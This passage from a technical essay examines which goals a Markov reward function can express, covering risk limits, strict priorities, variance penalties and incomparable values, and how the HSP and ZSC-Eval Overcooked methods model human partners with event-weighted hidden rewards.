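$$3 = 1 + \gamma(O) \times 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \gamma(O) = 2, \qquad 1 = 1 + \gamma(O) \times 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \gamma(O) = 0.$$

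The same discount would have to be both 2 and 0, so the goal violates temporal γ-indifference. Allowing discounts above 1, as Pitis does, would not help. The goal still satisfies the four classical axioms, because the partner assigns a utility to every history and values each lottery at its average utility.

A defender of the reward hypothesis will reply that the state should include the last soup served, so that "tomato after onion" and "onion after onion" become different steps. Without discounting, a reward of 1 for the first soup, 2 for a soup that differs from the last one and 0 for a repeat then gives $1 + 2 = 3$ for $OT$ and $1 + 0 = 1$ for $OO$. The state needs only one extra item, with three possible values (no soup yet, onion or tomato).

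The same repair works for a partner who judges an evening by its best dish. Once a dish has scored 5, it makes no difference whether the next one scores 3 or 4, but the difference between 6 and 7 still counts in full. No single discount fits both cases. If the state stores the best score so far, the reward can be any improvement on it. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the state and the reward unchanged but replaces the sum of rewards with, for example, their maximum, minimum or Sharpe ratio (the average divided by the standard deviation), and adapts standard learning algorithms to match. This is useful in practice, but it drops the "cumulative sum" in Sutton's hypothesis.

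Abel and colleagues approached the problem from the side of behaviour. In their thought experiment, a designer called Alice has a task in mind and writes a reward function for a learner called Bob. The environment has finitely many states and a fixed discount. Alice can describe her task in three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies;
- a partial ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
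- a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

Abel and colleagues proved that, for each kind of description, some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward. One of their counterexamples can be adapted to a cook who alternately puts down a plate and an onion, each time on the left or the right counter. The state records only which item the cook is holding. Alice wants plates and onions kept on separate counters but doesn't mind which goes where, so she accepts two policies: plates left and onions right, or the reverse.

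If both acceptable policies earn the highest possible return, left and right must be equally good for a plate, and equally good for an onion. Putting everything on the left, or everything on the right, then also earns the highest return, so no reward function can make only the two acceptable policies optimal. For a similar reason, no reward function can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just a position.

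Bowling and colleagues call this the *entailment* type of counterexample and trace it to the fifth axiom. Whether an onion should go left depends on where the plate went, just as the value of a tomato soup depended on the soup before it. Adding state solves this problem too, as Abel and others showed in a 2022 follow-up. Overcooked's state already includes what is on the counters.

In the other type of counterexample, *steady state*, two policies differ only in a situation that never arises. Imagine two cooks whose policies differ only in what they would do in a storeroom that neither can enter. If Alice accepts only the cook who would sweep it, no reward function can express her task, because both cooks earn the same return under every reward function. Her preference violates Bowling and colleagues' assumption that policies are equally good if they lead to the same lotteries over histories,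 but it violates none of the five axioms. Dismissing such a preference seems reasonable if the storeroom really is sealed, but less so if it is sealed only in the simulator.

A reward function can express some goals only if acceptable policies are allowed to differ in value. Suppose Alice accepts everything except putting both items on the right. No reward function can give the three acceptable policies exactly the same value without giving the fourth that value too. If their values may differ, a small penalty for each use of the right counter puts all three above the fourth.

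Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. It relies on the fact that a policy's expected return is linear in the rewards:

$$\text{return of } \pi = \sum_{s,a} \rho^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

where $\rho^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows.

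1. Compute the visit counts $\rho^{\pi}$ for every acceptable policy.
2. Do the same for their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one action.
3. Search for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and every neighbour a return that is lower by at least some margin. Make the margin as large as possible.
4. If the margin is positive, return the rewards. Otherwise, no reward expresses the task.

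The search is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time. This requires that rewards can be any real number. If they must come from a fixed finite set, the problem is NP-hard, and no known fast method always works.

Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate how common the failures are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of a small environment, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures therefore occur outside contrived cases too, but random sets of policies are a poor guide to what people want from a cook.

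### Limits on average risk

A user wants a kitchen robot to provide as much service as possible while keeping the risk of an allergic reaction at or below 1%. Plan $A$ is slow and safe, plan $B$ is fast but too risky, and plan $C$ is to keep the kitchen closed.

| Plan | Average service | Allergen risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 5 | 0% | yes |
| $B$ | 10 | 2% | no |
| $C$ | 0 | 0% | yes |
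| half $A$, half $C$ | 2.5 | 0% | yes |
| half $B$, half $C$ | 5 | 1% | yes |

The user prefers $A$ to $B$ because $B$ exceeds the limit. When each is mixed evenly with $C$, both mixtures are within the limit, and the user prefers the one containing $B$ because it provides more service. This reversal violates independence.

Continuity fails as well. Let plan $D$ provide 10 units of service at exactly 1% risk. The user ranks $D$ above $A$ and $A$ above $B$. Any mixture of $D$ and $B$ that contains some $B$, however little, exceeds the limit and is therefore worse than $A$. So no mixture of $D$ and $B$ is exactly as good as $A$. Bowling and colleagues construct similar violations for constrained Markov decision processes, the standard model for maximising one reward subject to limits on others.

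Subtracting a penalty for risk from the reward is the obvious defence, but it does not solve the problem. Suppose each percentage point of risk subtracts $\lambda$ units of service, so that $A$ is worth 5 and $B$ is worth $10 - 2\lambda$. The user wants the robot to choose between these two plans by a fair coin toss, which provides 7.5 units of service at 1% risk. But the robot always chooses $B$ if $\lambda$ is below 2.5, and always chooses $A$ if it is above 2.5. At exactly 2.5, every mixture is equally good, including the forbidden plan of always choosing $B$. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out more generally that the best policies for a constrained goal may all be random, whereas a reward always has a best policy without randomness.

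A defender of the reward hypothesis could instead object to the goal itself. When the coin lands on $B$, the robot carries out a plan that the user would have refused if offered it alone, and the defender can argue that a sensible user should either accept $B$ or refuse the toss. I think this argument works for one kitchen on one evening. It is less convincing for a health authority that wants to limit the average number of reactions across thousands of kitchens, because the toss keeps that average within the limit.

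Extra state doesn't help here. The robot could keep a running tally of the risk it has taken and stop at 1%, but that would be a different goal because it rules out the coin toss. The user's limit applies to an average over all the ways the evening could have gone, and the robot can't calculate that average from a record of one evening.

Hamidi and Deacon think that many biological goals have this form. An animal that gathers food within a "survival budget" of risk treats danger as a limit rather than weighing it against food. They accept that having several drives does not in itself rule out a single reward function. A fixed formula can combine the drives into one number, and if their relative importance changes with circumstances, the state can include those circumstances.

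### Strict priorities

A cook who will not accept any risk of fire for the sake of a soup violates continuity but can respect the other three classical axioms. In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that preferences that are complete, transitive and independent, whether or not they are continuous, can be represented by assigning each option a list of numbers instead of a single number. The lists are compared *lexicographically*, like words in a dictionary, so each entry matters only if all the earlier ones are equal.

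Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman extended this to sequences of events in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. With the memorylessness axiom added, utilities have the familiar form

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\,u(\tau),$$

where $e$ is an event and $\tau$ is what follows. The reward $r(e)$ is now a list, and the discount $\Gamma(e)$ is a matrix. Its shape lets high-priority entries affect lower-priority ones but never the reverse.

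Hausner's theorem leaves the length of the list open. To get a list of exactly two numbers, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called *Safety First*. It assumes an outcome $o^\dagger$, such as a fire, that is so bad that any chance of it outweighs everything else. For all lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes, and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q.$$

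Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes. A fire then has utility $(-1, 0)$ and a safe outcome has utility $(0, u')$, where $u'$ is an ordinary utility. Suppose one plan has a 1% chance of fire and otherwise yields 10 soups, while another has a 2% chance and otherwise yields 50. Their expected utilities are $(-0.01, 9.9)$ and $(-0.02, 49)$. The first plan is preferred because its first entry is higher, and the second plan's 40 extra soups do not affect the ranking.

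Goals with strict priorities are easier to work with than limits on average risk. If the diagonal entries of the discount matrices are below 1, a finite environment always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. Under limits on average risk, the best policy may have to be random and may depend on the starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to these limits violating independence, which strict priorities satisfy.

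The natural reply is that a large enough penalty for fire will do the same job. In one known, finite kitchen, this is right, at least for the best policy. Such a kitchen has finitely many policies without randomness. Let $\delta$ be the smallest nonzero difference in fire risk between any two of them, and let $M$ be the largest difference in expected service. Choose a penalty $K$ with

$$K\delta > M.$$

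The safer of two policies then has expected penalties at least $K\delta$ lower, which outweighs any advantage the other has in service. If two policies are equally safe, the one with better service has the higher expected reward. With $M = 10$ soups and $\delta = 1\%$, a penalty of 1,001 soups per fire is enough.

Suppose the same cook works in a kitchen where a shortcut yields 10 extra soups at a 0.001% risk of fire. The expected penalty is $1{,}001 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.01$ soups, so the cook takes the shortcut. A larger penalty does not solve the problem, because for any penalty $K$ there can be a kitchen where the shortcut's risk is below $10/K$. Even in the original kitchen, the penalty can rank policies wrongly once random ones are included. A policy that serves nothing at zero risk should rank above one that serves ten soups at a tiny risk, and randomising can make that risk as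 small as one likes.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* concedes that a simpler reward may be enough in a fixed, known environment, and that goals which allow no trade-offs may be uncommon. According to the same paper, Vamplew and colleagues concede less in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), a response to Silver and colleagues, where they argue that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour when safety is critical.

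Abel and colleagues proved that even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. So it is not safe to write one reward for a partner and reuse it in every generated kitchen.

Skalse and Abate identify a class of goals with this problem. They call these goals *modal* because they concern what is possible rather than what happens. Suppose a partner always wants to be *able* to reach the exit, whether or not they ever use it. For one kitchen, a researcher can list the positions from which the exit is reachable and penalise all the others, but the list is wrong for a different layout. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express any modal goal in a particular environment, but that no single ordinary reward can express it in every environment unless the modal part makes no real difference. A defender of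 the reward hypothesis could add "the exit is reachable" to the state, but then something has to compute it from the kitchen's rules. Skalse and Abate object that this defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents pursue a task in environments nobody has modelled.

### Several rewards at once

Strict priorities and limits are two ways to combine several rewards. Skalse and Abate asked which ways of combining them a single reward can reproduce. Their answer is that only weighted sums will do. If any reward ranks all policies as the combined goal does, then so does

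$$R(s,a) = w_1R_1(s,a) + \dots + w_kR_k(s,a)$$

for some fixed weights. They relate this to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

Independence fails for a partner who cares about fairness and judges a policy by whichever cook has the lower average score. Suppose policy $A$ gives the cooks 10 and 0, and policy $B$ gives them 0 and 10. The partner is indifferent between them, so by independence a coin flip between $A$ and $B$ should be no better than $B$. But the coin flip gives both cooks an average of 5, so the lower average rises from 0 to 5 and the partner much prefers it. A reward function can express the goal of a partner who wants each individual game to be fair, because the state can hold both cooks' scores and the reward at the last step can be the lower one.

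Several separate rewards can express more goals than a single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) counts a policy as acceptable if its expected return on each reward reaches a set minimum. In the example of the plates and onions, with a discount of 0.9, the discounted number of items that the cook puts down is 10. If every use of the right counter earns +1 on one reward and −1 on a second, and the minimum returns are 2 and −8, then the discounted number of items on the right must lie between 2 and 8.

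| Policy | Discounted items on the right | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| plates left, onions right | about 4.7 | yes |
| plates right, onions left | about 5.3 | yes |
| everything left | 0 | no |
| everything right | 10 | no |

Two rewards and two limits can therefore separate policies that no single reward could. Miura proved that enough rewards and limits can always separate acceptable deterministic policies from unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy has exactly the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. This never requires more rewards than there are unacceptable policies.

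The result is limited when the cook can act randomly. A cook who tosses a coin for every item also puts about half of them on the right, and so passes the test while mixing plates and onions on both counters. Adding more rewards would not exclude this cook, because the cook's visit counts are exactly the average of the two acceptable policies' counts and therefore meet any minimum that both policies meet. To exclude this cook, the state must record where the last plate went, and then one reward is enough.

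### Attitudes to risk

Some attitudes to risk are compatible with all four classical axioms. For example, the kitchen owner who prefers five soups every time to an even chance of ten or none might value a game with $n$ soups at $\sqrt{n}$. The steady pair is then worth $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the erratic pair $\tfrac12\sqrt{10} \approx 1.58$, so ordinary expected utility can express this preference.

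The difficulty is that the utility must be split into Markov rewards. Skalse and Abate proved that if two reward functions rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, and the discount is at least 0.5, then one return is a stretched and shifted version of the other. So no second reward function can turn the original return into its square root, its logarithm or any of the other curves economists use for risk aversion. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, which a Markov reward cannot take into account.

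The reply, again, is to add the earnings to the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, study this method in detail. They add one number, the *stock* $c$, which the agent updates after every reward:

$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, this is a running total. With discounting, the division by $\gamma$ keeps past earnings in the same units as future rewards counted from the present. For a goal that values a total of $x$ at $f(x)$, and with no discounting, the new reward for a step that earns $r$ is

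$$f(c + r) - f(c).$$

These differences add up to the utility of the final total, apart from a constant. For the owner above, the reward is 1 for the first soup, about 0.41 for the second and about 0.32 for the third.

The starting stock can also be chosen to set a target. A partner who wants exactly ten soups can start at −10 and use $f(x) = -|x|$, so that each soup too few or too many lowers $f$ by the same amount. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to reach various scores in the Atari game Pong, using the stock to specify the desired score. The same approach works for conditional value-at-risk, the average result over some worst fraction of cases. In a game of limited length without discounting, their method can optimise any expected utility of the total.

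Games without a time limit are harder. Suppose a partner wants only to maximise the chance of earning something, and at each step can either earn 1 and finish or earn nothing and wait. Waiting one more step does not reduce the chance of eventually earning the 1, so waiting always looks as good as finishing. An agent that reasons like this at every step waits forever and earns nothing. Ávila Pires and colleagues use this case to show that their method can fail in discounted games without a time limit when the utility function jumps. A kitchen game avoids the problem if it ends after 400 steps.

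Other attitudes to risk cause more serious trouble. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that maximises average return minus a penalty for variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, and then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives exactly 1 every time. If the penalty is three times the variance, the scores are

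$$1.5 - 3 \times 0.25 = 0.75 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0 = 1,$$

so the agent should choose the opposite of what it received. It can do this only if it remembers the first reward. Bowling and colleagues blame the fifth axiom and recommend adding the first reward to the state.

That is enough to find the best policy in this example, but a variance penalty also violates independence. By the scores just calculated, the agent prefers a certain 1 to an even chance of 1 or 2. If we mix each option evenly with a certain 2, the certain 1 becomes an even chance of 1 or 2, which scores 0.75. The original gamble becomes a 25% chance of 1 and a 75% chance of 2, with mean 1.75 and variance 0.1875, which scores about 1.19. The agent's preference therefore reverses, and no addition to the state can prevent this.

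The stock is not a general remedy for variance penalties. Ávila Pires and colleagues require a goal to be *indifferent to mixtures* for their method to be reliable. This means that if one policy is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must also be at least as good when the starting point is chosen at random. The same numbers show how a variance penalty can violate this condition. Suppose one starting point offers the choice between the certain 1 and the gamble, and a second gives a total of 2 whatever the agent does. Under the variance penalty, taking the certain 1 is at least as good as gambling from each starting point, but worse when the starting point is chosen by a coin toss.

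People's own choices can break independence too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites a paradox published by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953. Many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with a chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. When both options already carry a large chance of nothing, the same people often accept an extra 1% chance of nothing for a chance at the larger prize. No utility function for money is consistent with both choices. Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence by separating goals from behaviour, since people may pursue a consistent goal badly. This reply protects the hypothesis as a claim about goals, but it is less help to a researcher who needs a model of what people actually choose.

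### Values that cannot be compared

Completeness requires a partner to either rank or be indifferent between every pair of outcomes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* quotes the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that one thing can be greater than another only in some respect. A stick may be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it cannot simply be greater. Happiness and justice may be incomparable in the same way, as may a walk on the beach and a breakfast.

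Having no preference between two outcomes is different from being indifferent between them. A volunteer in a community kitchen might be unable to choose between feeding 100 people in a hurry and feeding 60 with time to talk to each of them. If the volunteer were indifferent, they would prefer feeding 101 in a hurry to feeding the 60. If they still cannot choose, the original two outcomes are not equally good, and neither is better. A single number per outcome cannot represent this, because equal numbers for the original pair would imply a preference for feeding 101, and unequal numbers would imply a preference within the original pair.

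Sutton replies that people make such trade-offs all the time. Another reply is that a reward can match every comparison the partner does make and fill in the rest arbitrarily. Abel and colleagues treat partial orderings this way, counting a task as expressed if the reward agrees with all the listed comparisons. The economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962, so dropping the axiom does not mean dropping utilities altogether.

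I think the second reply is good enough for modelling a partner only if the invented comparisons don't affect behaviour. A stand-in for the volunteer will always hurry or always talk, because the researcher had to choose a rate of exchange. The real volunteer might hurry on Monday and talk on Tuesday. Training several stand-ins with different rates would cover more of this behaviour, though none would have the volunteer's preferences.

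Hamidi and Deacon argue that completeness also fails for evolution. Grass and grasshoppers fill different niches, and there is no fact about which is better. This seems right, but it concerns a ranking of organisms, not the preferences of any one organism. A grasshopper could have complete preferences even if it is neither better nor worse than grass.

### What extra state can repair

Abel and Ho compare eleven *goal languages* (ways to write down a goal) by what they can express. They rate eight as more expressive than Markov reward, including constrained, lexicographic and risk-sensitive objectives and *satisficing*, which aims for a good enough result instead of the best one. The comparison depends on the baseline. For example, they rate average reward as more expressive, although Bowling and colleagues' theorem covers it as a case where the discount is 1.

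Their list of more expressive languages also includes temporal logic, which describes how events should be ordered in time. Researchers often turn such goals into *reward machines*, which add state systematically. A reward machine has a few internal states, each with its own reward function, and events such as serving a soup move it from one state to another. Alternating soups needs three states: nothing served yet, onion served last and tomato served last. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) points out that standard reward machines cannot count without limit because their memory is fixed and finite, and proposes a richer version that can. In a 400-step kitchen, every count is limited, so a finite machine is enough in principle, though it may be large. A tally of up to 20 soups multiplies the number of states by 21, and a second tally multiplies it by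 21 again.

Extra state distinguishes histories that used to look the same. It doesn't change how a partner compares lotteries over histories that were already distinct. If the state contains the whole history, any goal that obeys the four classical axioms can be expressed by a reward function, as shown earlier with utility differences. Adding state can therefore fix every failure that comes only from violating the fifth axiom: alternating soups, keeping plates and onions apart, judging an evening by its best dish, and valuing the total score in a way that is not proportional to it.

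If a partner's preferences violate completeness, independence or continuity, they still do after the state is expanded, because the lotteries where the violation occurs are still there. This happens with limits on average risk, strict priorities, variance penalties and values that cannot be compared. To model such partners, a researcher must either use a different kind of objective, such as several rewards with limits or an order of priority, or settle for a reward that gets the best policy right in one known kitchen.

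## Describing a partner's requirements as a reward function

If a partner's goal has a reward function, a researcher who has never met the partner must still guess which one. A Markov reward for even a small kitchen is a list of thousands of numbers, and almost none of the possible lists would describe any partner's goal. Researchers therefore build rewards from a few countable events and choose each event's weight from a short list of values.

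Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, described a partner's requirements as a reward function in a method called Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP). They illustrate the problem it addresses with a kitchen called Distant Tomato, which accepts soups made from three onions or three tomatoes, each worth 20 points. Tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is still the better choice. When Yu and colleagues trained a set of partners to maximise the game's own score, every partner cooked only onion soup. When an ego agent trained with these partners then played with a human who was filling a pot with tomatoes, it added onions, which made the soup worthless.

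HSP gives each partner its own objective. Adding more partners that all aim for the highest score would not have helped, because they would differ only in how they pursue it.

### The hidden-utility game

In a *hidden-utility Markov game*, two players share a kitchen but have different rewards. The ego agent follows a policy $\pi_a$ and maximises the task reward $R_t$, which here is the points for soup. The partner follows a policy $\pi_w$ and maximises a private reward $R_w$, which the ego agent cannot see. Write $J(\pi_a, \pi_w \mid R)$ for the pair's expected return under reward $R$. A solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies $(\pi_a^*, \pi_w^*)$ in which neither player gains by changing policy alone:

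$$J(\pi_a^*, \pi_w^* \mid R_t) \ge J(\pi_a, \pi_w^* \mid R_t) \quad \text{for every } \pi_a,$$
$$J(\pi_a^*, \pi_w^* \mid R_w) \ge J(\pi_a^*, \pi_w \mid R_w) \quad \text{for every } \pi_w.$$

Each policy is a *best response* to the other, so no other policy would earn a higher return with the same partner. Yu and colleagues approximate a solution by training the two policies together, each on its own reward, and then keep $\pi_w$ as a stand-in partner.

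The game makes no distinction between preferences and habits, so someone who keeps forgetting where the onions are also needs a private reward.

### Weights on events

Yu and colleagues restrict the private reward to a weighted sum of events:

$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = \phi(s, a_1, a_2)\cdot w = w_1\phi_1 + \dots + w_m\phi_m.$$

Each $\phi_j$ records whether event $j$ happens when the two cooks take actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state $s$. Apart from discounting, the return is then the number of times each event happened, multiplied by its weight. ZSC-Eval, the testing toolkit by Wang and colleagues, uses a similar sum. Both groups draw the weights from short lists:

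| Event | HSP, Distant Tomato | ZSC-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Take an onion from the dispenser | −5, 0, 5 | −20, 0, 10 |
| Take a tomato from the dispenser | 0, 10, 20 | no weight |
| Take a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 | −20, 0, 10 |
| Pick up a soup | −5, 0, 5 | −20, 0, 5, 10 |
| Put an onion in the pot | −10, 0, 10 | −20, 0, 3, 10 (any ingredient) |
| Put a tomato in the pot | −10, 0, 10 | −20, 0, 3, 10 (any ingredient) |
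| Deliver a soup | −10, 0 | −20, 0 |
| Stand still | no weight | −0.1, 0, 0.1 |
| Multiplier on the game's own reward | 0, 1 | 0.1, 1 |

In Distant Tomato, HSP has three more weights for how adding an ingredient affects the pot. One of them, either 0 or 10, is for "catastrophic" placements, after which the pot can no longer become a soup that earns points.

These lists contain guesses about people. No sampled partner dislikes fetching tomatoes, and on average two thirds enjoy it, which suits the problem that Yu and colleagues had already identified. About half of the sampled partners earn a bonus for ruining a soup. The lists for Distant Tomato allow 34,992 combinations, and Yu and colleagues trained partners on 36 of them.

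### A partner who prefers tomatoes

Suppose a partner in Distant Tomato has a weight of 20 for taking a tomato and 10 for putting it in the pot, −5 for taking an onion and −10 for putting it in the pot, and 0 for every other event. The game's own reward counts in full. If the partner makes a soup alone, its total reward without discounting is

$$\text{tomato: } 3\times 20 + 3 \times 10 + 20 = 110, \qquad \text{onion: } 3\times(-5) + 3\times(-10) + 20 = -25.$$

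This partner will make the long walk for tomatoes and would rather do nothing than make onion soup alone. If the game's reward is multiplied by 0, the totals are 90 and −45. The partner then gets no reward when a soup is served, but it still has a reason to want the pot emptied, because it cannot add tomatoes to a full pot.

More than half of the 110 comes from taking tomatoes out of the dispenser. The partner earns that part even if it leaves the tomatoes on a counter, so these weights also reward hoarding, at least until the counters are full.

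ZSC-Eval has kitchens with tomatoes but no reward weight for them, and every recipe in those kitchens contains an onion. The closest available partner gets −20 for taking an onion from the dispenser and 10 for putting any ingredient in the pot. Fetching and adding an onion therefore gives it a net reward of −10, while adding a tomato gives it 10, so it prefers to add tomatoes and leave the onions to the other cook. But the penalty applies only to onions from the dispenser, so it will still use any onion the ego agent leaves on a counter.

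### What the restrictions exclude

Wang and colleagues write their class of rewards as

$$r_w(s,a) = r(s,a) + \phi(s,a)\cdot w, \qquad |w_j| \le B_{\max} \text{ for every } j,$$

where $r$ is the game's own reward and at most $C_{\max}$ of the weights are not zero. In Overcooked, they set $B_{\max} = 20$ and $C_{\max} = 3$.

ZSC-Eval adds the game's reward $r$ to each partner's reward function to stop partners from sabotaging the game. A partner whose weights are all zero therefore tries to maximise the score. HSP, by contrast, can sample a partner with a multiplier of 0 on $r$ and no positive weights, which has no reason to cook.

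Whether adding $r$ removes every saboteur depends on the size of the other weights. With the full game reward, a delivery weight of −20 cancels the 20 points for a soup. If the game reward is multiplied by 0.1, a delivery is worth $2 - 20 = -18$. Such a partner wants the other cook to do the serving if the weight applies only to its own deliveries, and would want no soup served at all if it applied to both cooks' deliveries. In addition to adding $r$, Wang and colleagues discard any candidate that cannot complete a single delivery with its best response.

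The limit on the number of non-zero weights is meant to eliminate unusual behaviour. The lists in the table allow 864 settings of the event weights, and a limit of three leaves 274. That limit would exclude the tomato lover from Distant Tomato, who has four non-zero weights. It would also exclude someone who mildly dislikes fetching onions, fetching dishes, carrying soup and standing still, although such a person does not seem very unusual.

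Because each weight is bounded, the reward function cannot express an absolute prohibition. A partner whose weight on onions is −20 would not fetch one to complete a 20-point soup, but would fetch one for a soup worth 50. Someone who refuses to touch onions whatever the reward has a strict priority, which no finite penalty can reproduce in every kitchen.

Some limits come from defining the reward as a sum over events. The tenth onion changes the total by as much as the first, and anything missing from the list has no effect. Neither HSP nor ZSC-Eval has a weight for putting things on counters or taking them off, but in Counter Circuit, a ring-shaped kitchen that both groups use, passing onions across the middle counter is an efficient strategy. One of the scripted partners that Yu and colleagues wrote for testing only puts onions on counters. The closest match in their lists is a partner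 with a positive weight for taking onions from the dispenser, who has to put each one down somewhere before taking the next.

### A hidden reward for every policy

Yu and colleagues support their approach with a lemma and a theorem about private rewards in general, before they restrict these rewards to events. Lemma 5.1 concerns partners whose behaviour depends only on the current state, so they do not adapt during a game. For any such policy $\pi$, there is a private reward $R_w$ for which the game has a Nash equilibrium with $\pi_w^* = \pi$.

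As stated, the lemma has a proof that takes a few lines. Set $R_w = 0$ at every step, and let the ego agent play a best response to $\pi$. The partner earns 0 whatever it does, so it cannot gain by abandoning $\pi$:

$$J(\pi_a^*, \pi \mid 0) = 0 = J(\pi_a^*, \pi_w \mid 0) \quad \text{for every } \pi_w.$$

The ego agent already plays a best response, so it cannot gain either, and the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, as the lemma requires. The same zero reward works for a cook who loves tomatoes, one who hates them and one who walks into walls, so it contains no information about any of them.

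The proof in Yu and colleagues' appendix avoids this trivial answer by changing the objective. There, each player maximises the return plus a bonus for unpredictability:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the *entropy* of the player's choice, which is zero when the action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely, and $\alpha > 0$ sets the size of the bonus. If the private reward is zero, only the bonus remains, and the unique best response is to choose uniformly among the six actions, so a zero reward no longer explains every policy.

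Without the bonus, a reward cannot explain random behaviour. Suppose a partner fetches a tomato 90% of the time and an onion 10% of the time. If the partner maximises the plain return, both choices must be equally good, or it would always make the better one. But then a 50:50 split is also a best response, so no reward can single out the 90:10 split.

With the bonus, the best policy chooses better actions more often:

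$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing as well as possible afterwards. Yu and colleagues hold the ego agent's policy fixed and work backwards from $\pi$ to the rewards. The simplest reward that their construction allows is

$$R_w(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The average reward in each state is $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\alpha\log\pi(a \mid s) = -\alpha\mathcal{H}$, which cancels the bonus of $\alpha\mathcal{H}$. The future is then always worth zero, so $Q(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a \mid s)$, and the formula for the best policy gives back $\pi$. With $\alpha = 1$, the partner in the example gets a reward of $\log 0.9 \approx -0.11$ for the tomato and $\log 0.1 \approx -2.30$ for the onion.

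So the proof establishes more than the lemma needs, but, as with the +1 and −1 trick, nobody can write down the reward without already knowing the policy. The construction also works only if the policy gives every action a nonzero probability. For a partner who never takes an onion, the reward for taking one would have to be negative infinity, but the proof assumes bounded rewards.

### What the mapping does in the theorem

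Theorem 5.1 extends the lemma from one partner to a population. Let $P_H$ be the unknown distribution of human policies. Yu and colleagues prove that, for any error $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a distribution $P_R$ over private rewards, and a mapping $\tilde\pi_w$ from rewards to policies, with the following property. If an ego agent $\pi_A$ does as well as possible on average with the partners $\tilde\pi_w(R_w)$, where $R_w$ comes from $P_R$, then it is also nearly as good as possible with people:

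$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_H \sim P_H}\big[J(\pi_A, \pi_H)\big] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_H \sim P_H}\big[J(\pi', \pi_H)\big] - \varepsilon.$$

This sounds like a guarantee that stand-in partners can replace people. The proof shows how little the rewards contribute to it.

1. Round every human policy to the nearest policy on a grid, where all probabilities are multiples of $1/K$. The grid has finitely many policies, $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_M$. If $K$ is large, rounding barely changes anybody's return.
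2. For each $\pi_i$, use the lemma to find a private reward $R_i$, and make sure that no two policies get the same one.
3. Define the mapping by $\tilde\pi_w(R_i) = \pi_i$.
4. Give $R_i$ the same probability as the people whose policies round to $\pi_i$.

Averaging over the rewards is now the same as averaging over the rounded people, so the only error comes from rounding. Yu and colleagues show that this error stays below $\varepsilon$ if $K \ge 4|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}/\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2\big)$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward.

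A private reward can have several equilibria, and the mapping picks out the one in which the partner plays $\pi_i$. The proof doesn't require a training algorithm to find it. The rewards serve only as labels, as numbering the people from 1 to $M$ would, and under the plain return they could be completely uninformative. For example, $R_i$ could be the constant $i/M$ at every step, whatever anyone does. Every policy is a best response to a constant reward, so $\pi_i$ is part of an equilibrium, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

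The probabilities come straight from $P_H$, which the researcher lacks. The grid is also enormous. With six actions, a largest reward of 20, a discount of 0.99 and an error worth one soup, the formula requires $K \ge 240{,}000$. For a kitchen with 1,000 states, the proof's upper limit on the number of grid policies has more than 32,000 digits. Yu and colleagues suggest that a distribution over rewards can be much simpler than one over policies, because a few features typically describe what people prefer in Overcooked. That may well be true of people, but the proof does not use it. The proof also does not cover weighted sums of events, which in general cannot reproduce $\log\pi(a \mid s)$.

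### One behaviour, many rewards

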